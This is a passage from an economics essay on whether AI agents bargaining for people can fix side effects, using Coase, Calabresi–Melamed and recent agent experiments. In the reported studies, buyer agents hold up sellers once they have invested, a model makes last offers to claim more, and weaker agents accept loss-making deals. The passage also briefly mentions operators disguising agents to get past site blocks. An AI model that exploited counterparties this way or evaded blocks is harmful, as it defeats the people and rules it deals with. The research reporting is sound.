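Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wanted the machine. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted it, but a court could not, so the contract could not tie the price to the adaptation. The agents played 288 games under each contract. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with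 the same structure.

| Contract | After the seller's decision | Humans who invested | Agents that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer offers any price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, with $15,000 named as a usual price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buyer may pay $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer may pay $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

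The plain option works because the buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted machine worth $22,000 but not for an unadapted one worth $10,000, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting it. If the buyer may also let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can wait until the seller has paid for the adaptation and then offer $1,000. Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents separately what they would pay for an adapted machine, and none offered more than $1,000. Every buyer agent refused to sign at the fixed price, because it gives the seller no reason to adapt the machine.

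Hoppe and Schmitz thought that people treated the price in the contract as what each side was entitled to, even when it wasn't binding. The agents showed no sign of this. Removing the instruction to maximize profit didn't change how often they invested. When Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted machine, adapting it became a waste of money, and none of the 48 sellers did it. This suggests that the agents weren't just repeating a textbook answer that options protect investment.

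GPT-6.1 Sol was on at least one side of every game. Each game was a single encounter, so the agents had no reputation to protect. Repeated dealings might restore some of the restraint that people showed, as repetition restored some cooperation in *CoopEval*.

### What enforcement needs

A contract that excludes renegotiation is hard to enforce. If the seller has not adapted the machine and the option lapses, the machine is still worth $10,000 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. Both would then want a new deal, so neither would complain to a court about it. A program that controls the machine could block its release, but only if the parties cannot bypass the program.

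For ordinary deals about traffic, the site owner must at least know who the operator is, because an operator that can open a new account after breaking a promise has little reason to keep it. Somebody must also record the number of batches in a log that neither party can alter. The parties may need *escrow*, in which a third party or a program holds the operator's money and releases it once the owner has done its part. If they disagree about what happened, a court or an arbitrator must be able to enforce a ruling against a person or company with assets.

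Existing standards for communication between agents cover only part of this. Albayaydh and Zhao describe Agent2Agent, a protocol adopted by more than 150 organisations that lets agents find each other and exchange messages. Its signed "agent cards" make it harder to impersonate another agent, but the protocol doesn't ensure that a deal is efficient, or even that both sides gain. Albayaydh and Zhao added a layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it, which made outcomes more consistent for both models they tested. This layer can catch an offer that breaks the rules, but it can't verify whether a batch really does harm of 3.

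The British research agency ARIA is funding work on secure dealings between agents with different interests. This work is the subject of Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026). The law may be further behind. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which describes a market where AI agents did all the trading, concludes that legal frameworks for such agents do not exist yet. That may overstate the gap, since contract law already covers many sales made through software.

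### Payment for not doing harm

Coase thought that threats, such as the web operator's threat to send a useless fifth batch, would not change the final outcome. But the legal economist Robert Cooter argued in *The Cost of Coase* (1982) that bargaining can break down even when it costs nothing, because no rule settles how the parties should share the gain, and each may use threats to get more of it. If the other side doesn't believe a threat, the party that made it may carry it out to be taken seriously next time.

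A site that pays for restraint also attracts people who only want the payment. Suppose somebody spends 1 to rent enough computers to do 10 in harm, and the site pays 5 to be left alone. The extortionist gains 4 and the site loses 5, so together they are worse off by 1, and nobody has gathered any prices. The site can't easily refuse extortionists while paying honest operators, because its logs don't show why an agent wants to send a batch. An operator who values the fourth batch at 1 makes the same demand as one who is bluffing.

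Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. An operator could deposit 20 with a program that returns the money only if the site pays or the agent floods the site with requests. Backing down would then cost the operator 20, so the site would have good reason to believe the threat. If the site has a right to refuse traffic and can enforce that right, the operator has nothing to threaten it with.

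None of the experiments described here let an agent do harm in order to be paid for stopping, but some models do take risks to get a larger share. In six-message negotiations with exact values, GPT-5.1 used the fifth message in 17 of 30 cases to make a last offer that the other side had to accept or get nothing. In 13 of those 17 cases, it claimed a larger share than in its previous offer.

### Unequal negotiators

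The side with the better negotiator can get more of the gain without making any threats. For Project Deal, in December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them without consulting them again. In the market whose results counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

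Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was, with the same buyer.

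The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their worse prices. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Anthropic was testing its own models on its own staff. The price differences may also overstate the stronger agents' bargaining skill, because those agents may have obtained better prices partly by finding better opportunities.

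A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share of the gain. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models did, but the pattern didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the more capable models in their study, yet it kept only 27% of the gain when selling to leading models from other companies.

A lopsided price only moves money from one side to the other, but when weaker agents fail to make a deal, both sides lose what they would have gained from it. Weak agents can also agree to deals that hurt the people they represent. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A program that checks whether a deal is profitable before the agent accepts it would prevent most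 of these losses, if the operator can specify what the task is worth.

### Which obstacles cheap communication removes

The usual reply to these objections is that software agents make it easy to exchange offers, keep records and monitor each other. Project Deal gives this some support, since few people would spend an evening haggling over something worth $12. Small deals, like the one to stop the web agent's fourth batch, become worth making if two agents can settle them for a fraction of a cent.

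Easy communication does not affect the Myerson–Satterthwaite result, which already assumes that talking takes no effort. It helps with hold-up only if the records lead to a payment the other side can't escape. It also makes extortion easier, because one operator can send the same demand to thousands of sites.

Monitoring may reduce private information more than conversation can. Both sides could use server logs to measure how much harm a batch does, so that only its value to the operator stayed private. If the price equalled the harm, the operator would pay to send every batch whose value exceeded its harm. But an owner who can set the price will usually charge more. If the harm is 0.2 and the value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the owner does best by charging 0.6, and half of the worthwhile batches are never sent. The operator would send them if a rule set the price at the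 measured harm, which is one argument for making operators pay damages instead of leaving the price to negotiation.

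## When many parties are affected

An agent's traffic often harms more than one party. Imagine that 50 small websites share a server, and that an errand on any of them slows them all. If every owner has the right to refuse, the operator needs 50 acceptances. Suppose each owner receives a fair offer and accepts with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept is

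0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

With ten owners, the chance that all of them accept would be about 60%. For an even chance with 50 owners, each would have to accept with a probability of about 98.6%. A few unread messages and misunderstandings are enough to stop the deal, even if no owner is greedy. Software can reduce refusals of that kind by explaining the offer again. It is less clear that software can help with owners who refuse because they gain by refusing.

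### Holdouts and free riders

Suppose the errand is worth 100 to the operator and harms each of the 50 sites by 1, for a net gain of 50. The operator offers contracts that pay only if every owner signs. Once 49 owners have agreed to take 1 each, the last can demand up to 51, because the operator gets nothing without that signature. Every owner would therefore like to sign last, and one who delays for this reason is called a *holdout*.

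If the agent may send freely, the owners have to pay the operator to restrain it. Suppose the errand is worth only 19.5 to the operator but does 50 in harm to the owners. The owners should pay to stop it, but an owner who contributes nothing gets the same relief as the rest, so each is tempted to *free ride* by letting the others pay.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier accounts of the theorem overlooked what "voluntary" means. In their model, each person first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain, without friction. In the example, 20 owners are enough to buy off the errand. If exactly 20 take part, each pays 0.975 to avoid a harm of 1 and gains 0.025. None of them will leave, because the deal would cost the other 19 more than the harm they would avoid. The 30 who don't take part pay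 nothing and gain 1 each.

That outcome is efficient but fragile. If taking part costs each owner 0.03, the 20 participants would lose by coming. Each member of a group of 21 would gain slightly more, but then any one of them could leave and let the other 20 pay. So nobody takes part, and an errand worth 19.5 goes ahead and does 50 in harm. Dixit and Olson also find outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one. They outline a form of coercion that would restore it. Hong and Lim tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory and also found that groups fell short of full efficiency (*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, 2016).

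Cheap software could bring the cost of taking part below 0.025. But the owners would still have to agree on which 20 of them pay, and each would rather be among the 30 who don't.

### Private losses in a large group

The previous section showed that two parties who know only their own payoffs will miss some worthwhile deals. A large group can miss nearly all of them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group says yes when it should falls to zero as the group grows. Their paper includes an example where this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

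Suppose the harm to each site on the shared server is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and everyone knows that the errand is worth 0.7 per site to the operator. The average harm is 0.5, so with many sites the errand is almost certainly worthwhile. But with 50 sites, each owner knows that their own claim hardly affects whether the deal goes through, so each has a strong incentive to claim a harm close to 1. If they all do, the operator cannot compensate them, because the errand is worth only 0.7 per site.

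By the same calculation as for two parties, an owner with a harm of *c* counts as if the harm were 2*c*. That gives these limits for the best possible bargaining procedure:

| Owners who must agree | Chance that the errand is worthwhile | Best possible chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 99% | 13% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | Under 0.1% |

Changing who holds the right doesn't help. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, illustrates this with a factory that pollutes a town. If each resident can veto the pollution, residents overstate their suffering to get more compensation. If the factory may pollute freely, they understate it so they can contribute less toward paying the factory to stop. In a large town, either kind of misreporting is enough to prevent a deal.

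Neeman proposes dividing the right. The factory may produce up to some level, and the residents may refuse anything beyond it. A resident who exaggerates the harm may get more for allowing extra pollution but may also have to pay more to reduce the pollution already allowed, and these two incentives can offset each other. Where a suitable division exists, a whole range of them works, so lawmakers don't need to find one exact level. Where none exists, an arbitrator has to force some people to accept the result, though a well-chosen division keeps this coercion small.

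The theorem also depends on the losses being independent. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) studies losses with a common cause, such as scientific findings that change everybody's opinion of a pollutant at once. A mediator who has heard from 49 people can then make a good guess about the fiftieth, which weakens that person's bargaining position. Pesendorfer shows that in a large group the project can then go ahead whenever it should. Harm from web traffic probably has such a common cause, since heavy requests slow every site on the server. But the payments needed for Pesendorfer's result are hard to imagine in practice. In the simplest version, people who report a high loss receive money only if everybody else reports one too.

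### Three firms and no stable deal

A group can fail to settle even when everybody knows everything. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which two factories, A and B, pollute the air around a laundry, C. Acting alone, they earn $3,000, $8,000 and $24,000. They can also cooperate:

| Who cooperates | Their joint profit | Profit of all three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $35,000 |
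| A and B | $15,000 | $39,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $39,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $39,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close and for the laundry to pay them. If the factories have the right to pollute, however, any two firms can leave the deal and make their own. To keep them all in, A and B must together receive at least $15,000, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These amounts add up to $82,000 and count every firm twice, so a stable deal would need at least $41,000, but the firms have only $40,000 to divide. Economists call the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on the *core*, and here the core is empty.

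One possible division gives A $4,750, B $9,750 and C $25,500. B and C then leave and take $10,000 and $26,000. A is back to $3,000 and offers B a deal that is better for both. That leaves C alone, so C makes an offer to A, and the bargaining continues endlessly.

Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, show that the problem disappears if the factories are liable for the pollution. Together the factories can earn at most $15,000, which is less than the $16,000 the laundry loses when both operate, so they close. Who holds the right therefore affects whether the parties settle, even when bargaining costs nothing.

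In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He worked through the cycle, splitting each gain equally, and found that the firms would average about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would do better under the original division, so they would want a contract that kept them to it. Under his version of the contract, a factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and the laundry would pay $20,000 to a factory it left out of a new deal.

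A program that holds deposits could enforce penalties like these cheaply. But making offers cheaper without making them binding might only let the firms go round the cycle faster. Guzzini and Palestrini find that a fixed transaction cost per deal makes an empty core less likely, a constant cost per member makes no difference, and a cost that rises faster than membership makes an empty core more likely. A large enough loss of reputation for breaking deals keeps the three-way agreement stable once the firms have reached it, but does not guarantee that they will reach it.

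### The case for bargaining at scale

The most ambitious reply to these results is Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that societies regulate noise, fumes and construction with blunt rules mainly because transaction costs are high. He expects most of those costs to disappear if everyone has an AI agent that knows their circumstances and negotiates for them.

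In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, and the family's agent posts a high price for diesel trucks on their street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road. A ban would treat essential and frivolous trips alike. Similarly, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and set a single price for a factory's extra emissions. Without agents, the residents would probably never organize, and the factory would pay nothing.

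Krier expects holdouts and proposes several ways to restrain them. When a developer wants to build, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same amount. Krier reasons that an owner who overstates their minimum risks losing the deal without getting a larger payment. People who keep naming extreme prices would also pay a regular tax on the price they name. A group that blocks a project would have to reimburse those who lose out as a result, such as tenants who would have had cheaper homes.

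Governments could pay for a good agent for people who cannot afford one, much as they pay for public defenders, or give them computing credits. Krier leaves the initial assignment of rights to law and democratic politics rather than to agents, and suggests that some questions, like the character of a neighbourhood, should be decided by a vote in which everyone counts equally. Courts would still enforce the contracts, and the state would still forbid dangers that no payment could make acceptable.

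In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree that agents could sharply reduce transaction costs. They also expect better market rules to become practical with agents. For instance, some matching systems need each person to rank thousands of options, which an agent could do from a short description of what the person wants.

Shahidi and colleagues are less sure about the overall benefit, because making messages easier to send can create a new side effect. When AI can tailor a job application with almost no effort from the applicant, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Each applicant gains a little from sending one more and ignores the time the employer spends on it. Shahidi and colleagues think platforms may have to charge for posts or limit them, deliberately restoring some of the barrier that agents removed. Rothschild,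 in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, adds that large platforms could keep communication difficult by restricting outside agents, to stop their customers from leaving.

### Which obstacles computation removes

Agents would clearly help with unread messages, lost paperwork and the effort of organizing 10,000 people. They could also deal with unstable coalitions by using enforceable deposits. Krier's pooled offer shows why the holdout problem is harder.

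In the example of the 50 sites, harms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errand is worth 35 in total. If everybody must agree to one common price, it has to satisfy the owner with the largest harm, which will usually be close to 1. The operator would then have to pay about 49 for an errand worth 35, so the deal fails even though the total harm is only about 25. If the software instead pays each owner the figure they enter, an owner who adds 0.1 almost certainly gets 0.1 more, because one inflated figure hardly affects whether the total stays below 35. When all the owners inflate their figures, the deal fails again. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem applies to every such procedure, however fast the software runs.

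The owners can avoid the need for unanimity by agreeing in advance to follow a majority vote. If the operator offers 0.6 to each site, about 30 of the 50 owners vote to accept, and the errand goes ahead for a total payment of 30. Owners with harms above 0.6 lose up to 0.4 each. An owner who joined before knowing the harm to its own site would expect to gain 0.1 on average, so such a club could start voluntarily. But owners who already know that they are unusually sensitive would stay out and keep the vetoes that the operator needs to overcome.

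The tax on stated prices has a similar catch. Suppose an owner with a true loss of *c* names a price *p*. Let *S*(*p*) be the chance that somebody pays it, and *t* the tax rate. The owner expects to gain

(*p* − *c*) · *S*(*p*) − *t* · *p*

If an owner raises the price slightly above the honest one, each unit of increase earns *S*(*c*) on average, where *S*(*c*) is the chance of a sale at the honest price, and adds *t* in tax. The owner is therefore honest only if the tax rate equals that chance, and overstates if the rate is lower or understates if it is higher. The chance varies between owners and requests, so a single rate cannot make them all honest, although it can discourage absurd demands.

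The tax also falls hardest on people with the largest real losses. In Krier's example, the family with the asthmatic child would pay more than its neighbours to keep the same trucks away. The tax has to be compulsory, since nobody who planned to name an extreme price would volunteer for it. Krier stresses that the institutions around his agents can be voluntary, but the parts that would stop a determined holdout work by taking away the right to refuse without paying. That may well be worthwhile, but it makes the scheme a mixture of bargaining and Pigouvian charges.

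Agents may even make holding out easier. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people settle partly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent can easily keep many negotiations open for months. Paying affected parties also encourages false claims. If every resident receives 0.6, someone who can pass as 20 residents receives 12, so the scheme needs reliable proof of identity before it pays anyone.

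### Barter between language-model agents

Current agents have difficulty coordinating even when none of them has a reason to hold out. Imas and Krishnan tested this in an experiment they describe in Alex Imas's newsletter. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and took one action per round. Pairs traded without trouble, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. An agent that wants apples must find another that has apples and wants what it can offer, or arrange a chain of trades. The number of possible pairs grows from 28 with 8 agents to 66 with 12.

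A central planner improved the results only slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs did little more. The agents never used the IOUs as money, although they could explain in conversation why money would help. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange with money and posted bids, every agent got what it wanted, and the effort grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

This gives some support to Krier's view that the right institutions can make large markets of agents work, though here people had to design the institution. The experiment provides little evidence about side effects that a whole group shares. An exchange lets one agent buy apples while another buys chickens, but it can't sell a quiet server to one owner and a busy one to another when all 50 owners are on the same slow server and get the same speed.

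### A harm spread across rival firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study a side effect that spreads across a whole industry. In their model, each firm decides what share of its workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm *s*, but the displaced worker spends less, which costs all the firms together ℓ in lost sales. With *N* firms, the firm that did it bears only ℓ/*N*. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate *k*. A firm acting alone automates a share

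(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

of its tasks, while the share that maximizes the firms' combined profit is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. In one of their illustrations there are seven firms, the wage is 1, *s* is 0.7, ℓ is 0.35 and *k* is 1. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would give them all higher profits and leave the workers better off too.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then ask whether bargaining could close the gap. Workers, perhaps represented by AI agents, could negotiate severance pay. Severance pay makes automation less attractive and keeps up spending, but it closes the gap only if it replaces all the lost spending. Most of the lost sales fall on other firms, which have no part in the negotiation.

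The firms could also bargain with each other. Their formulas give the following results, with profits measured against no automation at all, as a percentage of a firm's original wage bill:

| Firms in the agreement | Members automate | Outsiders automate | Member's extra profit | Outsider's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | – | 1.6% |
| Six of seven | 40% | 65% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
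| All seven | 35% | – | 6.1% | – |

An agreement between all seven would be best for the industry, but each firm does better if the other six sign and it stays out. Dixit and Olson described this free riding, which remains even if every contract is perfectly binding. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily verify how much their rivals have automated, and that layoffs are hard to reverse once somebody breaks the agreement. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. That slightly overstates the case, because the difficulty of checking on rivals is itself a transaction cost that better auditing would reduce.

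A tax works in the model because no firm can opt out. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task, the part of the loss that falls on rivals. In the example this is 0.30, or 30% of the wage, and it lowers the share of tasks each firm automates to 35%. If the government returns the money to the firms in equal shares, they earn as much as under the full agreement. It could also spend the money on retraining, which would reduce the lost spending and therefore the tax needed later. If AI also raises output per task, firms automate to take sales from each other, and this rate is too low.

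These results come from a model, not from evidence about actual layoffs, and they assume that displaced workers end up with less to spend. If the workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. To tax automation, the tax authority would have to measure it, though it can demand payroll records that a rival firm could not.

### Parties who cannot bargain

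Bargaining takes account only of those who take part. Suppose a truck can use either of two streets. On the first, residents' agents charge a total of 5 for the fumes, equal to the harm residents would suffer. On the second, the fumes would do 8 in harm, but nobody there has an agent, so the price is zero. The truck takes the second street and does 3 more in total harm than it would have on the first. Bargaining can therefore shift harm onto people who have no agents.

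The publicly funded agents Krier proposes would correct the price on the second street, but they would not make its residents richer. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a rich factory the right to pollute at a low price, and suggests giving everyone a basic allowance to spend through their agents.

Some affected parties cannot have an agent represent them because nobody knows who they are. An operator can see which website its agent visits, but not which other sites share the server or whose pages load more slowly. Pedestrians who breathe a truck's fumes may never learn which truck it was. An agreement with the known parties covers only part of the harm, and those who sign it have no reason to look for the rest.

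People who are not yet born cannot negotiate or appoint a representative. If an agent's operator and a landowner agree to drain a wetland, they can divide the whole gain between themselves and leave the loss to later generations. A trustee could negotiate for those generations, but would have to guess what they would want, and they could not dismiss the trustee for guessing badly. A regulator who sets a charge has to make the same guess, but the charge applies even if the operator and the landowner would both prefer to ignore it.

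## Who holds the right, and how it is protected

When a bargain fails, people have only what the law gives them by default. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, divide that default into two decisions. A legal system first decides whose interest prevails if nobody agrees otherwise, for example whether an operator's interest in sending requests comes before a site owner's interest in a fast server. The winner holds an *entitlement*, and the legal system then decides how to protect it. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, anyone may take it by paying a sum that a court or another outsider sets. Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder may not transfer it, even to a willing buyer.

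The same thing often has more than one kind of protection. A neighbour can get a house only by buying it, the government can take it and pay compensation, and an owner who is drunk cannot validly sell it. Similarly, a website owner might have a right to refuse routine data collection, a right to damages only for an accidental outage, and no right to sell its users' medical records.

Calabresi and Melamed point out that a state still chooses who holds the right when it does nothing. If the law leaves accident victims with their losses, it has entitled the injurer not to pay, and the state will stop the victim's friends from taking the money by force. Without any enforced entitlement, the stronger or shrewder side wins, as happens when a site blocks agents and an operator disguises its agents to get past the block.

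If efficiency is the only aim, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of a side effect on whoever can avoid it most cheaply or, if nobody knows who that is, on the party who can most easily correct a mistake by making a deal. Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, repeat an example about a beach. (James Krier, a law professor, is not the author of *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.) If the public has a right to use the beach, a landowner who wants privacy must find and pay every visitor. If the landowner holds the right, they can sell access with a gate and an admission charge. The owner of a busy website is in the landowner's position, because they can post one price for all operators but could hardly pay each of them to stay away. When 50 sites share a server, deals are difficult whoever holds the right.

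### Four rules for the web agent

Lawyers writing about pollution had recognized three combinations of who holds the right and how it is protected, and Calabresi and Melamed added a fourth. All four can apply to the web agent whose batches are worth 10, 7, 4 and 1 and harm the site by 3 each.

In one arrangement, a property rule protects the site, which means the agent needs the site's permission. In software, that permission could be an access key that only the site can issue. New York courts long applied a property rule to pollution. *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970) recounts an earlier case in which a pulp mill that had cost more than a million dollars polluted a stream beside a farm. The farmer's loss was small, but the court ordered the mill to stop, and the mill could reopen only on terms the farmer accepted.

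In *Boomer*, New York's highest court moved to a liability rule. Dust, smoke and vibration from a cement plant had damaged neighbouring properties. The trial court put the permanent loss at $185,000, while the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The judges ordered the plant to stop polluting but agreed to lift the order once the company paid the neighbours for all past and future harm. For the web agent, a meter could charge the operator 3 for each batch and credit the site.

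One judge dissented, calling this "licensing a continuing wrong" and arguing that a company that had already paid would have no reason to pollute less. The majority thought the risk of such payments would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. That may be true of companies that have not yet paid, but the dissent was right about the one that had. If the web operator could buy permanent access for 9 per errand, the harm of three batches, it would send the fourth as well. Charging for each batch avoids this because the operator would have to pay for the fourth too.

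The operator may instead have a right to send traffic freely, protected by a property rule, so the site has to pay the operator to send less. In Coase's case about the smoking chimneys, the neighbours who had raised their wall were in this position. An agent system works this way by default if traffic is unlimited and free.

The fourth combination also gives the right to the operator but protects it only with a liability rule, so the site may stop the agent if it pays the operator's assessed loss. An Arizona court reached a similar result in *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), apparently without knowing of Calabresi and Melamed's article. A developer had expanded its retirement community, Sun City, toward a cattle feedlot until flies and smells made the nearest homes hard to sell. The court ordered the feedlot to close but made the developer pay a reasonable part of the cost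 of moving or shutting down. Krier and Schwab note that the fourth rule would instead have let the developer choose between paying and putting up with the smell. In software, the site could have a stop button that automatically paid the operator 1 for giving up the fourth batch. The site would not pay another 4 to stop the third batch, which harms it by only 3.

The rules lead to different results if the parties make no deal. In the last column, the site can install the cache, which costs 4 and removes all the harm.

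| Rule | Batches | Operator | Site | Joint gain | Joint gain with cache available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site's permission needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator pays for harm | 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Operator may send freely | 4 | 22 | −12 | 10 | 18 |
| Site may stop agent by paying | 3 | 22 | −10 | 12 | 18 |

If there is no cache, both liability rules lead to three batches without any negotiation. Lawmakers can then decide who holds the right on grounds of fairness. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and pollutes a rich neighbourhood. If the factory has to pay damages, it might close and the workers would lose their jobs. Under the other liability rule, the homeowners can make the factory switch to better coal by paying the extra cost. They will do so only if clean air is worth that much to them, and the workers lose nothing either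 way.

The cache changes the ranking because an owner whose losses are fully covered has no reason to install it. If the payment were a fixed 3 per batch, regardless of harm to the server, the owner would install the cache and keep the money, and the joint gain would be 17.

### Penalties beside the four rules

A penalty can also produce three batches, but it does not give the site a right. Polinsky (1979), in *Controlling Externalities and Protecting Entitlements*, treats taxes and subsidies as a third approach alongside property and liability rules. Krier and Schwab sort such measures by who pays and who chooses. A company that faces a pollution tax chooses between polluting and paying, while a homeowner must pay property tax whatever they do. Damages and a tax both leave the web operator to decide how many batches to send. They differ in who receives the money:

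| Charge of 3 per batch | Operator | Site | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages paid to the site | 12 | 0 | – |
| Tax paid to a regulator | 12 | −9 | 9 |
| Deduction from the agent's reward | 21 | −9 | – |

The joint gain is 12 in each case. Because the deduction exists only in the agent's training, the site owner cannot raise it, or waive it for an agent that brings in customers. An impact penalty therefore leaves the right with the operator and relies on the designer to limit how the agent uses it.

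A tax also requires more information than damages do. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* notes that a tax has to reflect everything that significantly affects the expected harm, while liability requires only a measure of the harm that occurs. A batch might do harm of 0.1 at night and 8 during a ticket sale. A flat tax of 3 would be too high at night and too low during the sale, but damages can match the actual loss. A tax works better when injurers can escape being sued, because it applies even if victims can't trace them. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* uses comparisons like this to explain why governments mostly limit such taxes to pollution and rely on liability elsewhere.

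### The dispute over the standard advice

Calabresi and Melamed argued for liability rules mainly because bargaining can be too costly. In their example, a town wants a park on land divided into 1,000 parcels. Each parcel is worth $8,000 to its owner, or $8 million in total, and the park would be worth $10 million to the townspeople. If enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the town never gets the park. If a court sets the price, owners can no longer hold out for more. Many later writers turned this into the standard advice to use property rules when bargaining costs are low and liability rules when they are high.

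In *Resolving Nuisance Disputes* (1980), Polinsky tested that advice by relaxing the ideal assumptions one at a time. If the parties cooperate, the court knows everything, and moving income between the parties costs nothing, an order to stop and an award of damages work equally well. Strategic bargaining alone does not change this. If redistributing income is also costly, damages work better for large groups, but neither remedy is generally better for small ones. If the court can also make mistakes, neither is generally better even for large groups. Polinsky had already rejected a general preference for liability rules in *On the Choice Between Property Rules and Liability Rules* (1978), because they are limited in how they can redistribute income.

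In an example from Krier and Schwab, pollution does $120,000 in harm, and the polluter could prevent it for $100,000. If the court underestimates the harm at $90,000, the polluter pays that amount and keeps polluting, which wastes $20,000. In the web example, damages of 8 per batch reduce the joint gain to 7. The gain would be 10 if the agent could send freely, and zero if it needed permission that nobody managed to negotiate. So damages set at the wrong level may do better or worse than a property rule, depending on who would have held the right.

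Krier and Schwab argue that the standard advice is circular. It recommends liability rules when bargaining is difficult, with the usual qualification that property rules are better when damages are difficult to assess. But both difficulties often have the same cause. Negotiating with the 50 owners on a shared server is hard because there are so many, and a court would have to assess 50 losses. An owner who can hide a true valuation from the operator can also hide it from a judge.

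Courts also tend to set damages too low. They usually award the market price of what someone has lost, but most people who value their property at less than that have already sold it, and those who still own theirs often value it more. A hobbyist's photo archive may have no market price.

Another objection is that people have less reason to learn to bargain if courts regularly set a price when bargaining fails. Krier and Schwab think that a firm refusal to step in would encourage better ways of making deals. They offer no measurements of this effect, and it would do little to help the people whose disputes went unresolved in the meantime.

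Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, defend liability rules for harms such as pollution and car accidents. In Krier and Schwab's summary, damages based on even a rough estimate of harm make the injurer compare costs and benefits, while a property rule that nobody can bargain around leaves the right where it started. Kaplow and Shavell imagine a court that thinks harm is equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500 and awards the average, $1,000. Suppose the court also thinks the injurer's cost of preventing the harm is equally likely to be $700 or $1,300. A strict ban would cost $1,000 on average, as would leaving the injurer free to cause harm. With damages of $1,000, the average cost falls to $850, because the injurer knows the actual cost of prevention and prevents the harm only when that cost is $700.

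Krier and Schwab reply by asking where the court would get the three figures and their probabilities. This matters because biased damages can remove the benefit. If the court set damages at $600, the injurer would always cause the harm and pay, and the average cost would return to $1,000. If prevention cost $700 or $900 instead, a ban would be better than damages of $600.

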